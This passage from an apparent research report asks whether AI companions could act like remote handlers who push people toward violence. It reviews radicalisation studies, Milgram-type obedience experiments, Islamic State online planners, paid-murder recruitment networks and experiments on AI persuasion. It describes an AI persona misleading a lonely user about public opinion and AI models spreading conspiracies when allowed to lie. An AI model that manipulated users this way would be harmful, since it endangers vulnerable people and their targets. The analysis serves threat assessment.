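The review doesn't quite show that personal ties, such as the one a handler offers, matter more than media. For attitudes, exposure to radical media ranks above having deviant peers, though the margins of error overlap. For behaviour, radical peers and online contact with extremists have moderate correlations, but there is no estimate for passive exposure to media to compare them with. The more useful result for judging remote handlers is that online contact correlates with behaviour about as strongly as radical peers in general do, though the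 estimate for online contact comes from only two samples.

These correlations also don't establish causes, as the reviewers warn. Of the 206 samples, 186 were cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured everything at one time. A man may become violent because of his extremist friends, or look for extremist friends because he has already decided on violence. The studies of behaviour are somewhat better, because many recorded factors present before the violence. But there are few of them. Twelve compared terrorists with the general population or with non-violent radicals, and some others relied on what people admitted doing.

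A correlation of 0.30 can also sound more alarming than it should. A study of 100 attackers and 100 other people would find that correlation if 65 of the attackers and 35 of the others had radical friends. If one person in 10,000 in the whole population attacks anyone, and radical friends are as common in each group as in the study, people with such friends would have a risk of about 1.9 in 10,000, and people without them about 0.5 in 10,000, a ratio of roughly three and a half. Even if the friends caused the entire difference, they would add only a little over one chance in 10,000. For a target who was already much more likely than average to attack, the same ratio would mean a far larger increase.

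Behaviour correlated most strongly with factors that predict ordinary crime, above all previous imprisonment. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme*, which covers this review among others, repeats that some of the factors most central to existing risk assessments are only fairly weakly related to radicalisation. *Is radicalization a family issue?*, a systematic review of family influences, links having extremist relatives to more radicalisation and commitment to one's family to less. A handler therefore competes for influence with the other people the target cares about.

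### Need, narrative and network

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski combines these influences in a theory often called the 3N model, after need, narrative and network. The need is to matter and to have other people's respect, which Kruglanski calls significance. The narrative is an ideology in which violence is a way to earn significance. The network is the people who promote the narrative and honour those who live by it. Kruglanski regards revenge, grievance and devotion to a leader as special cases of the search for significance.

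McCauley and Moskalenko find Kruglanski's theory ambitious but very general. They doubt that it differs much from older theories in which people turn aggressive when their status is lower than they think it should be. They also point out that an official could more easily look for a grievance or a militant friend than for a quest for significance. The correlations of 0.14 and 0.11 in the table are also small, but they test the need for significance by itself, and Kruglanski's claim is about all three parts combined.

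A single companion could supply the three parts to very different degrees. Narrative is the easiest to supply because it consists of words, and most experiments on AI persuasion come closest to measuring this part.

A companion could increase or reduce a person's need to feel important. In the Australian sting, Carrick got admiration for violent talk. A companion that admired him for his homework or his knowledge of planes might have met the same need and left him with less to prove. Officer A, who handled Nuttall, went further and threatened to withdraw approval, which made the need more urgent. Under the 3N model, the danger lies in making someone's sense of importance depend on violence, not in making them feel important.

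The network is the hardest part to supply. Marc Sageman, whose work McCauley and Moskalenko review, studied 172 participants in jihad against the West and found that family and friendship ties were key to how they got involved. Most foreign fighters who went to Iraq travelled in small groups. Friends can shame someone who hangs back, and they can go with him when he acts. A companion that exists only as text cannot go with him, and it is one voice rather than several.

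An AI persona may still be able to imitate some of what a network does, much as one police officer played both of Carrick's admirers. McCauley and Moskalenko now call for more attention to what people believe the wider public thinks, because that belief can encourage or discourage political violence. A persona could mislead an isolated user about public opinion without introducing him to anyone.

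Some attackers also had almost no social network. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a type of lone attacker with a grievance, weak social ties, mental health problems and experience with weapons. They also argue that losing social connections opens a person to new people and ideas and makes other routes to violence more powerful. A companion could be the most important relationship such a person has. But the loneliness that gives the companion its influence would exist without it, so researchers would have trouble separating the companion's effect from the effect of loneliness.

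### What people do when someone tells them to

Laboratory experiments can show, within limits, what happens when one person directs another to cause harm, which risk-factor studies can't. In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning. Each participant, the "teacher", had to punish another man, the "learner", for wrong answers by pressing switches marked with rising voltages, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the baseline version he screamed from the next room, and an experimenter told the teacher to continue whenever the teacher hesitated.

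In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, nearly two-thirds of participants reached the maximum of 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions, in which 323 of 740 participants, or 43.6 per cent, reached that level. The rate varied widely between versions.

| What happened in this version | Participants | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read out the questions | 40 | 92.5% |
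| Two other teachers urged the participant to obey | 40 | 72.5% |
| Baseline: experimenter present, learner audible next door | 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter left and put another apparent volunteer in charge | 20 | 55% |
| Learner sat in the same room | 40 | 40% |
| Experimenter left recorded instructions | 40 | 37.5% |
| Participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter left and gave a phone number | 40 | 22.5% |
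| Another apparent volunteer suggested the shock levels, without authority | 20 | 20% |
| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 20 | 20% |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 20 | 15% |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 40 | 10% |
| Participant chose the shock level | 40 | 2.5% |

The last row lets us estimate the average effect of a handler, which sting cases never allow. With an experimenter directing them, 25 of 40 people gave the maximum shock, compared with one of 40 when participants could choose the level themselves. The second group had the same machine and the same learner but no one telling them to increase the shocks, so the average handler effect is the difference of 60 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because Milgram ran the versions one after another over nine months, but it is still strong evidence that direction can make ordinary people do what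 almost none of them would choose to do.

The other rows suggest when a handler's direction would be weaker. Obedience fell when the experimenter left the building, and Haslam and colleagues found that his distance still mattered after they allowed for other differences between versions of the experiment. Obedience fell further when participants saw someone else refuse or heard one experimenter contradict the other. The police may have cut Nuttall off from similar dissent when they discouraged him from seeking religious guidance elsewhere.

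Obedience was highest when somebody else pressed the switches. The three Newburgh recruits were in a similar position, having agreed within days to keep watch while Cromitie planted the bombs. A handler may find it much easier to get help with an attack than to get someone to carry it out.

The version with another volunteer in charge is harder to interpret. Its rate, 55 per cent, is close to the baseline, even though the man giving the orders had no scientific standing. Haslam and colleagues think that commentators have overestimated the importance of an authority's legitimacy and overlooked the importance of explicit directions. With only 20 participants, the result could easily be a fluke. But if it is right, a handler's credentials matter less than a willingness to tell people what to do.

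Ethics committees would no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) tested 70 adults on a version that stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first protests. In the main condition, 70 per cent were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version. Of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, 79 per cent continued to the end. If the same proportion of Burger's had done so, about 55 per cent of those in the main condition would have reached the end.

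Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a similar shortened experiment in Poland but left out the learner's demand to be released. Participants heard at least three times that they could leave and keep their money, yet 36 of 40 pressed all ten switches. In a second group, where participants first taught the learner the material, 31 of 40 did so. The difference could be due to chance, although the teachers needed more prompting. The lower number fits the low rate Milgram found when the learner was the participant's friend or relative. People seem less willing to hurt someone they have a bond with.

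### Why they carried on

Researchers disagree about why so many people kept going, and the answer affects how much of Milgram's result could apply to a handler who communicates only by chat. Milgram thought people in such situations enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling fully responsible. Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants identified with the experimenter and his science, and pressed the switches because they believed in the project. They call this "engaged followership".

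Part of their case comes from a prison simulation they ran with the BBC. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* reports that men randomly assigned as guards or prisoners did not automatically adopt these roles. They acted as group members only when they identified with the group, and the prisoners' shared identity helped them overthrow the guards. A committed faction later plotted to impose a much harsher regime.

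The evidence for Milgram's own experiments is more indirect. Observers read descriptions of each version and estimated how strongly a participant would identify with the experimenter or with the learner. *Shock Treatment* reports that obedience was higher in the versions where observers expected more identification with the experimenter, but acknowledges that these estimates are guesses made long afterwards. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea directly with an online task. In the first two studies, people completed more trials when they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science. The difference did not appear in the third study.

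Grzyb and Dolinski are unconvinced. They note that for one of the versions with the highest obedience, observers had expected participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, which is the opposite of what the theory requires. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the supposed study was a commercial marketing test. They lean towards Milgram's agentic state, but they also describe a third explanation that seems at least as promising, which is that participants dreaded a confrontation. An average of 11 per cent went to the end in versions where they could stop without clashing with the experimenter face to face, compared with 55 per cent in versions where stopping meant a clash.

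If fear of making a scene explains much of the obedience, a chatbot would get little of it, because a user can close the app without facing anyone. Cromitie avoided Hussain for six weeks by not taking his calls. If identification explains more, a companion chatbot that supports the user's cause and has kept him company for months might have considerable influence. Obedience was low when the experimenter left the room, which somewhat favours the first explanation, but his leaving may also have weakened the participants' identification with him. A user who is attached to a companion may also hate to disappoint it even though he could leave at any time, and none of these experiments measured that.

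Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, draws on archival research to argue that many of Milgram's participants doubted the shocks were real, and that interviewers pressed them afterwards until they described what they had done as obedience. Both claims, if true, would make Milgram's famous figure less frightening. But doubt can't be the whole explanation. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a series of experiments on coercive orders, including orders to give another person real shocks, in which 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed. Those volunteers did have better reason than Milgram's to trust that the harm was tolerable, since no ethics committee would have approved shocks that could seriously injure anyone.

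### An invitation to a burglary

Milgram's participants thought they were doing something legal, under the eye of a respected university. In 1975 the psychologists Stephen West, Steven Gunn and Paul Chernicky published *Ubiquitous Watergate*, an experiment in which people received an invitation to commit a crime. An experimenter whom many of the students knew as a local private investigator approached 80 of them, and then showed each one a detailed plan to break into an advertising firm. The purpose and the terms varied:

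| What the investigator told the student | Agreed |
|---|---|
| A government agency wanted the burglary and guaranteed immunity from prosecution | 45% |
| A rival firm wanted the burglary and the student would earn $2,000 | 20% |
| The burglary was only a test of whether the plan would work | 10% |
| A government agency wanted the burglary but offered no immunity | 5% |

Each group had only 20 students, so the 5 per cent is a single person and none of the percentages is precise. The difference between the first row and the last is still large. Government backing alone persuaded almost no one, and the promise of immunity raised agreement by 40 percentage points. The students' main objection seems to have been the risk of getting caught. Money had a smaller effect, though the $2,000 was far less than the $250,000 Hussain offered Cromitie.

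Agreement here meant consenting to take part and come to another planning meeting. The researchers stopped there, so no break-in took place. Some of the students who said yes would surely have changed their minds when the time came to do it. Burgling an empty office is also very different from killing someone.

These experiments show that a stranger can get a substantial minority of ordinary people, and under some conditions a majority, to go along with apparent harm or a crime within a single session. Small changes in the situation can reduce this to almost nothing, so it is wrong to claim that a fixed share of the population would "obey".

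We can't use Milgram's and West's studies to set an upper limit on what a handler might achieve over months, because no participant had a relationship with the person giving the instructions. We also can't use them to set a lower limit for a chatbot, because an experimenter in the room has an advantage that a chatbot lacks, and an official-looking setting reassures people that nothing too terrible will happen. Someone with a bomb outside a synagogue has no such reassurance. On the other hand, Milgram and West, unlike police handlers, didn't pick people who already talked about violence.

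### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

A handler has more time than an experimenter, so he can start with a harmless favour and ask for a little more on each occasion, as Officer A did with Nuttall. McCauley and Moskalenko include this "slippery slope" among the ways people come to act violently, sometimes without having radical ideas first. Social psychologists study a much milder form called the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have granted a small request are more likely to grant a bigger one later.

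Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated the effect in 1966 in *Compliance Without Pressure*. They phoned Californian housewives and asked a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards to list the contents. About 53 per cent of the women who had answered the earlier questions agreed, against 22 per cent of those who had not been called before. In a second experiment, people who had put up a tiny sign about safe driving became far more willing to have a huge, ugly one in the front garden.

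Later studies found a much smaller effect. In a 1983 meta-analysis, *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, Arthur Beaman and colleagues concluded that the effect was real but weak, and that nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. A year later, James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon also judged the effect small, even in the best conditions. Burger, reviewing the literature a decade before he repeated Milgram's experiment, attributed the uneven results to several processes, some of which increase compliance while others reduce it. People who have done a favour may come to see themselves as helpful, which makes them more likely to agree again. But they may also feel that they have done their share, especially if the same person immediately asks for more.

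Nearly all of this research concerns good causes and minor inconveniences, so applying it to violence is a large extrapolation. A person who fills in a questionnaire and then lets a survey team into the house has done two things of the same kind, but someone who runs an errand and then plants a bomb has knowingly crossed a moral line.

Milgram's procedure is closer to the case that matters, because the voltage rose by only 15 volts at a time and no switch was much worse than the one before. Many psychologists think these gradual steps help to explain why people continued. The finding that 79 per cent of those who went past the first protest also went to the end is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the people most troubled by hurting the learner had already left at 150 volts. Those who remained would have been more compliant than average even if the steps had no effect.

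The stings are just as ambiguous. Nuttall's errands grew into a bomb plot, but he had told Officer A about his plans for jihad on the day of the first favour. Cromitie did none of the smaller tasks that Hussain set him in their first autumn, and David Williams joined the plot without doing any.

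## Recruiters who direct violence by message

Unlike police handlers, remote recruiters want the attack to happen, and some of the people they target have gone on to kill. They work entirely through messages, as a chatbot would, although some also use them to arrange weapons and cash. The best-documented recruiters are Islamic State members who coached sympathisers abroad, criminal networks that hire teenagers, and online communities that groom children.

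### Islamic State's planners

HSToday gives the usual definition of a "virtually planned" attack, in which Islamic State operatives guided the attacker through sustained online contact and he had not, for instance, trained or fought with the group. From about 2014, a dozen or so English-speaking members of the group in Raqqa, Syria, wrote to Americans on Twitter and encrypted apps. The FBI called them "the Legion". Their best-known member was Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker who died in an airstrike in August 2015.

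In *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes (2017) used court files to work out how much these planners mattered. They counted 38 Islamic State-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. At least eight, or 21 per cent, involved messages with a planner. Planners also appeared in six other terrorism cases, some of which concerned travel to Syria.

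In several of the cases the two researchers describe, the recruit sought out the planner. Munir Abdulkader, from Ohio, had been supporting Islamic State on Twitter for months when he contacted Hussain. Emanuel Lutchman, from Rochester, New York, found the contact details of another planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, in an Islamic State document. Munther Saleh wrote to Hussain on behalf of a friend who wanted to die attacking the police. He asked whether their religion allowed this, and Hussain said it did.

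The planners also approached people themselves. In 2014 Hussain and another Legion member asked Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, from Minnesota, to carry out an attack in the United States. He refused, even though he had spent months debating with Islamic State members online. His refusal is on record only because he later lied about the contact and prosecutors charged him for it. The Legion wrote to Americans systematically, so others probably refused too, but nobody has published a count.

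Abdulkader and Lutchman both wanted to join Islamic State abroad, but their planners talked them into attacking at home. Al-Sudani told Lutchman that he first had to prove himself with an attack in the United States, and promised to vouch for him in Libya afterwards. The size of the handler effect depends on which outcome is measured. The planners may have greatly raised the chance of an attack in Ohio or New York while lowering the chance that either man would fight overseas. Their effect on whether the men became violent at all could have been small.

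The planners mostly supplied encouragement, religious approval, advice, and sometimes the name of a person to kill. They also asked for videos that Islamic State could release after an attack, which promised the attacker an audience. They rarely provided money, and the sums were small. Al-Sudani arranged for $700 to reach Mohamed Jalloh, a former US National Guard soldier.

Al-Sudani also introduced Jalloh to a man in the United States who could help him, but the man was an FBI informant, so the introduction probably made a successful attack less likely. All three of Lutchman's accomplices were also working for the FBI. Both men therefore had two sets of handlers at once, recruiters who wanted deaths and people gathering evidence for the FBI, and nobody can say how much each influenced them.

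The attackers reached their chosen target in only one of the eight American plots. In May 2015 Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi tried to shoot people at a contest for cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, and died before they could get inside. The FBI's director said that one of them had exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas, reportedly Hussain, on the day of the attack. The FBI could not read them. Simpson had also been asking a recruiter in Somalia what his dreams meant, and the recruiter passed on a sheikh's answer that the virgins of paradise were waiting for him. The recruiter had the same kind of spiritual authority over Simpson that Officer A had over Nuttall, although Simpson had tried to join a jihadist group in Somalia in 2009, well before any of these conversations.

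Two arrests give the clearest sign that targets followed instructions. Hussain had told Usaamah Rahim and Fareed Mumuni, Saleh's friend, to be ready to fight if the authorities came for them. Rahim went for investigators with a knife, and they shot him dead. Mumuni stabbed an FBI agent, whose body armour saved him. Both men were already committed to violence, but Hussain seems to have influenced when and whom they attacked.

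### How many plots had a planner

Planners were more common in Europe. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes cite a count of 38 plots and attacks linked to Islamic State there between 2014 and October 2016, half of which involved online instruction. Rachid Kassim, a French member of the group, may have been behind more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016. He also appears to have been in contact with the two teenagers who murdered an elderly priest in northern France that summer.

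The share seems to have been lower recently. European authorities foiled 73 jihadist plots between January 2022 and March 2025, and the suspects in 20 of them, or 27 per cent, had contact with an online coach. Those 20 included 16 of the 43 plots that involved only adults and 4 of the 30 that involved a minor. One possible reason for the difference is that teenagers give themselves away online more often than adults do, so police may have caught some of them before a coach found them.

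These percentages are upper limits on the share of plots that coaches caused. If 27 per cent of the foiled plots involved a coach, removing every coach would have prevented at most 27 per cent of them, and fewer if some suspects would have plotted anyway. The limit would be higher if police missed some contacts. As with stings, there is no public count of the people coaches approached.

*The Islamic State's Khorasan Province* (Krause, 2025) examines seven plots in Europe between 2020 and 2024 with links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Six involved remote contact, but this doesn't show how common remote contact is among plots in general, because Krause selected plots with a plausible connection to the branch. All seven failed. Prosecutors dropped the charge of planning an attack in one case and never brought that charge in another.

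In 2020 five Tajik men in Germany were planning to travel to Tajikistan until a contact in Syria reportedly persuaded them to attack in Germany, much as Hussain had redirected Abdulkader. Two years later a 16-year-old in Germany received bomb-making instructions from a man in Afghanistan. He had trouble getting the materials and was afraid of being caught, so he decided to use a knife instead, and police arrested him before he could attack. A remote planner can send any amount of advice, but recruits have to carry it out themselves. Krause notes that remotely guided attackers usually lack training, which makes their plots less complex.

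A simple attack needs very little advice. In August 2024 a Syrian man, Issa Al H., stabbed people at a street festival in the German city of Solingen, killing three and injuring ten. DW's *Germany* (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, Islamic State members had assured him through a messaging service that the group would claim the attack and use it as propaganda. He told the court that he couldn't bear to see people dancing in Germany while children were dying in Gaza. The court sentenced him to life in prison in September 2025. If both accounts are right, the grievance and the weapon were his own, and his contacts offered recognition. He may have needed that promise to act, or he may have already decided to attack and wanted the group to claim it.

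At about the same time, in a chat that lasted from the end of August to early September 2024, a 15-year-old boy in western Germany said he was willing to attack Jewish institutions. Landgericht Wuppertal's *Urteil im Strafverfahren gegen einen Jugendlichen* (2025), the regional court's announcement of the verdict, reports that he was sentenced to two and a half years' youth custody and could still appeal. The judges took into account that he was in a personal crisis and that professional recruiters had taken him in. Within weeks, then, a recruiter got a troubled boy to declare himself willing to commit murder. He was convicted of making that declaration, which doesn't establish that he would have carried it out.

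### Killing for pay

Foxtrot, a Swedish criminal network, recruits teenagers to kill people they have never met. In the BBC report *Adolescentes recrutados para matar*, Sandford (2026) attributes about 35 murders in Europe to the network. Police call this business "violence as a service".

Johannes Natland, a Norwegian, was 18 when he flew to Britain in March 2025. Vibe 107.6's *Norwegian teenager found guilty of flying to UK to carry out hit* reports that Foxtrot offered him €25,000 and recruited him days before his arrest. A fixer directed him to hidden cash, guns and bullets. Armed police arrested him at a hotel in Huddersfield, where he had two guns and £2,000. According to the CPS, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, nobody has identified the intended victim. A jury convicted Natland of conspiracy to murder after a retrial.

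In February 2025 Attila Azimov, also 18, shot and killed Murad Abdelkader, a 20-year-old student on his way home from a shift at McDonald's. Abdelkader was the wrong man, according to Nasha Niva's account of the BBC's reporting. Azimov is serving a life sentence. NDTV's *How Agent 47 Turned European Teenagers Into Real-Life Assassins* reports that police believe the same teenage recruiter, who called himself "Generalen", found Natland, Azimov and a 17-year-old who shot a man dead in southern Sweden.

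In these cases, it is unusually clear what the recruits would have done alone. Natland had no known quarrel with anyone in Huddersfield, and Azimov could not recognise the man he was meant to shoot. Left alone, each had practically no chance of attacking that victim, so nearly all of the risk that they would do so came from the people who hired them. They might still have committed some other violent crime, perhaps for another gang.

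Even if Azimov had refused, someone might have died, because Generalen could have offered the job to another teenager. The network treats its recruits as replaceable, as reflected in the title of ta3's *Lacní a nahraditeľní* ("cheap and replaceable", 2026). Stopping a recruiter could therefore prevent several murders, even if stopping one recruit prevents none.

The Slovak broadcaster also reports that Foxtrot almost never has to pay its recruits, because police catch them so often. The recruits are motivated by the promise of money, which can be sent by message as easily as a sermon can. But a recruit has to believe the promise, and Natland had good reason to, since he found real cash and guns where the fixer said they would be.

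Foxtrot advertises jobs on Snapchat, Telegram and Signal, so some recruits presumably come to it looking for work. Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts* describes recruits as young people without a criminal record. A criminal history was among the stronger correlates of radical violence in the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, so paid recruiters seem to reach some people whom the review's risk factors would miss. Politiet's *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025), a statement by the Norwegian police, adds that recruits may want status or a sense of belonging as well as money.

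### Official figures and state sponsors

In April 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, and eleven countries set up a task force called Grimm to deal with this trade. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* gives its arrests for the first six months:

| Role | Arrests |
|---|---|
| Recruiters | 84 |
| Perpetrators | 63 |
| Enablers, who help with the practical side | 40 |
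| Instigators, who order the violence | 6 |

The task force arrested more recruiters than perpetrators, probably because it was looking for recruiters, while local police would often catch the attackers. Euronews (2026) reports that Grimm had identified more than 1,400 people with links to the trade by the end of its first year. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) reports five more arrests in August and September 2026.

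These figures exclude people who saw an offer and ignored it, and they don't show how many jobs the recruits completed. Catherine De Bolle, who stepped down as Europol chief in May 2026, told ABC News (2026) that the recruitment was happening on an "industrial scale".

Governments use the same market. The United States and Britain have imposed sanctions on Foxtrot over violence against Jewish and Israeli targets in Europe on behalf of the Iranian regime. Police believe its leader, Rawa Majid, lives in Tehran. A teenager who takes such a job doesn't have to care about Iran or Israel, or even know who the client is.

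Russia has bought arson in a similar way. Dylan Earl, a young British man, was in touch over Telegram with people connected to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. In March 2024 he organised a fire, which other young men lit, at a London warehouse that held goods bound for Ukraine. A court jailed him for 17 years in 2025. As in Newburgh, winning over one person gave a handler access to several more.

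### 764 and Terrorgram

The networks known as 764 and the Com consist largely of teenagers who abuse other children online. Members befriend a child, obtain compromising images and then use threats to demand more from the child, including self-harm. According to LBC, some of this abuse starts in groups where people discuss their wellbeing and then moves to encrypted chats. The violence these threats cause is mostly against the children themselves.

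Court cases have begun to show how many children one member can target. The BBC's *Gangs of teen boys target thousands of girls online* describes a boy who started offending at 14. Images on his devices showed that he had targeted at least 50 to 100 children, and a youth court in Southampton gave him an 18-month rehabilitation order. His is one of the few cases with a rough number of people approached, though police said they couldn't tell how many victims he had. The images also don't show how many children blocked him before he got anything he could use. *Europol Operation Targets Online Network Exploiting Minors* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a year-long operation across 28 countries led to 30 arrests connected to the Com.

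Attacks on strangers seem to have a different cause. HOPE not hate's *State of Hate 2025* (2025) describes a 14-year-old in Stockholm whom police arrested in 2024 after he stabbed people, most of them elderly, on eight occasions. He called himself "Slain764" and ran the local section of No Lives Matter, an affiliated group devoted to offline violence. Nothing in that account suggests anyone was blackmailing him. He had a rank and a name to live up to, and he seems to have wanted an audience, since he filmed most of the attacks.

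His position also makes it hard to say who the handler was. As the boy running the local section, he encouraged others while they encouraged him, and no single relationship accounts for what he did. It is unclear whether the group made him violent or gave an already violent boy somewhere to show off.

Terrorgram, a neo-Nazi network of Telegram channels, offered adults and teenagers a similar reward by celebrating people who had carried out racist massacres as "saints" and encouraging readers to join them. American prosecutors charged two alleged leaders, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, in September 2024 with offences that included soliciting murder, and Humber pleaded guilty in 2025. The indictment connected the network to a 19-year-old who shot two people dead outside a gay bar in Bratislava in 2022. Many other people read the channels and didn't carry out a shooting. Humber's plea establishes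 that she urged people to kill, but not whether the Bratislava gunman would have attacked without her channels.

### What each recruiter added

| | Islamic State planners | Paid recruitment | 764 and Terrorgram |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motive supplied** | Religious approval and the promise of recognition | The promise of money, such as €25,000 for Natland | Status among peers; threats against the children whom members abuse |
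| **Means supplied** | Mostly advice, occasionally a little money | Guns, bullets, cash and directions | Mostly encouragement and propaganda |
| **Duration** | From under a month (Lutchman) to about half a year (Jalloh) | Days, in Natland's case | Seldom clear from the public record |
| **Outcome** | Most known plots failed, but some attackers killed people | About 35 murders attributed to Foxtrot since 2022 | Serious harm to the abused children, and some attacks on strangers |

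The cases in the column with the least persuasion had the fastest recruitment and the most murders. Foxtrot offered Natland money and solved the practical problems, including the supply of guns, without having to change his beliefs or build a long friendship with him. Several jihadist plots had failed because of trouble getting guns, and in two of Krause's seven cases the suspects tried to get firearms and couldn't. However, the comparison somewhat understates how persuasive the planners were, because many of the people they tried to persuade were under surveillance before they could act, whereas a teenager with no record and no ideology gives the police little to notice.

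### Without money, blackmail or an audience

Without money to offer, Foxtrot's recruiters would have little to persuade people with. Status and belonging might attract a few recruits, but nothing suggests that Natland would have flown to Britain to kill a stranger as a favour to someone he had known for a few days. In West's burglary experiment, too, hardly anyone agreed to take part unless the investigator offered money or immunity from prosecution.

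Blackmail is just as hard to replace. Members of 764 use threats to make children do things they plainly don't want to do. These cases show what coercion can achieve, but they provide little evidence about friendship or argument.

The Islamic State planners are the best test of whether words can push people to violence without money or blackmail, and they did get some people to act. But they offered more than conversation, since Hussain wrote from Raqqa as a member of a group that held territory and would show an attacker's video to the world. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes thought that planners might lose credibility with Western sympathisers if they lost such a base. An AI companion that nobody else knows about could praise a user every night, but it could not offer a movement's backing unless the user believed that the movement existed, as Carrick did.

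Most of the planners' targets had sought out the planners, or at least the cause. Abdulkader, Lutchman and Saleh wrote to the planners first, and Justin Sullivan had murdered a neighbour months before he planned the attack he told Hussain about. Ali-Skelton, whom the planners asked directly, said no. A handful of court cases can't establish a rule, and planners may have drawn in others who never went far enough to be charged. Still, the known cases fit better with planners directing people who were already moving toward violence than with planners turning peaceful people violent.

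The children whom 764 members find in support groups were looking for someone to talk to, not for violence. Many people open a companion app for the same reason. These cases show that a stranger can do terrible harm to someone who came only for company, but they mainly involve children who hurt themselves under threat, rather than children whom a sympathetic listener talked into attacking someone else.

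## What AI personas have been measured to do

No experiment has measured whether a chatbot can make someone violent. Researchers have measured what chatbots write, what people think after talking to them, and a few harmless things people do afterwards, such as giving money to charity. Very few people who approve of violence ever commit it, so even a large effect on opinion would be weak evidence about attacks. Tests of what chatbots write are weaker evidence still, because the people reading the replies are researchers posing as users.

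### Changing opinions in one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were writing to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

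| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

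AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers had it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

*Just the Facts* (2026), which tested how AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, also found that facts matter most. Belief fell by about 12 points even when the AI wasn't told to persuade, as long as it could offer relevant facts and counterarguments. The AI reduced belief clearly less when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference.

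Handlers in the stings seldom relied on facts. Hussain offered money, and Officer A used friendship and fear, so winning policy debates doesn't show that an AI can do what they did. But an AI could still supply a false story about who is to blame for someone's troubles. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI with permission to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterward than those who heard the case against it.

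However, a later correction reversed that effect, and instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened it. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. The arguments for a conspiracy also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards.

Costello's participants were undecided, but many of the people the police worry about already have a grievance, and the risk is that a chatbot will harden their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested this on issues such as housing and immigration. An AI instructed to strengthen people's existing views failed to do so, and the conversations only made people less confident in them, for up to 21 days. This is encouraging, though housing policy rarely makes someone want to hurt a particular person.

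An AI can shift people's opinions without being told to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, participants placed their opinion on a scale ten points wide, from "not far enough" to "too far". An AI that argued for "not far enough" moved them about one point toward that end, and an AI with no instruction to take a side moved them 0.37 points in the same direction.

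People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The topics were trivial, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A user who thinks his companion has a mind of its own might argue with it more, which would remove the AI's advantage.

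Most of the change in opinion fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports an earlier experiment, found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. None of these experiments tested what happens when the message is repeated, as a handler who meets someone every week can do.

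### Getting people to give money

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour. In their last experiment, participants talked for about ten minutes to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. People gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI, and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

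These people gave real money, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But they gave at most a pound, which they had just received, to a charity that few people object to. When the researchers offered them another pound about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

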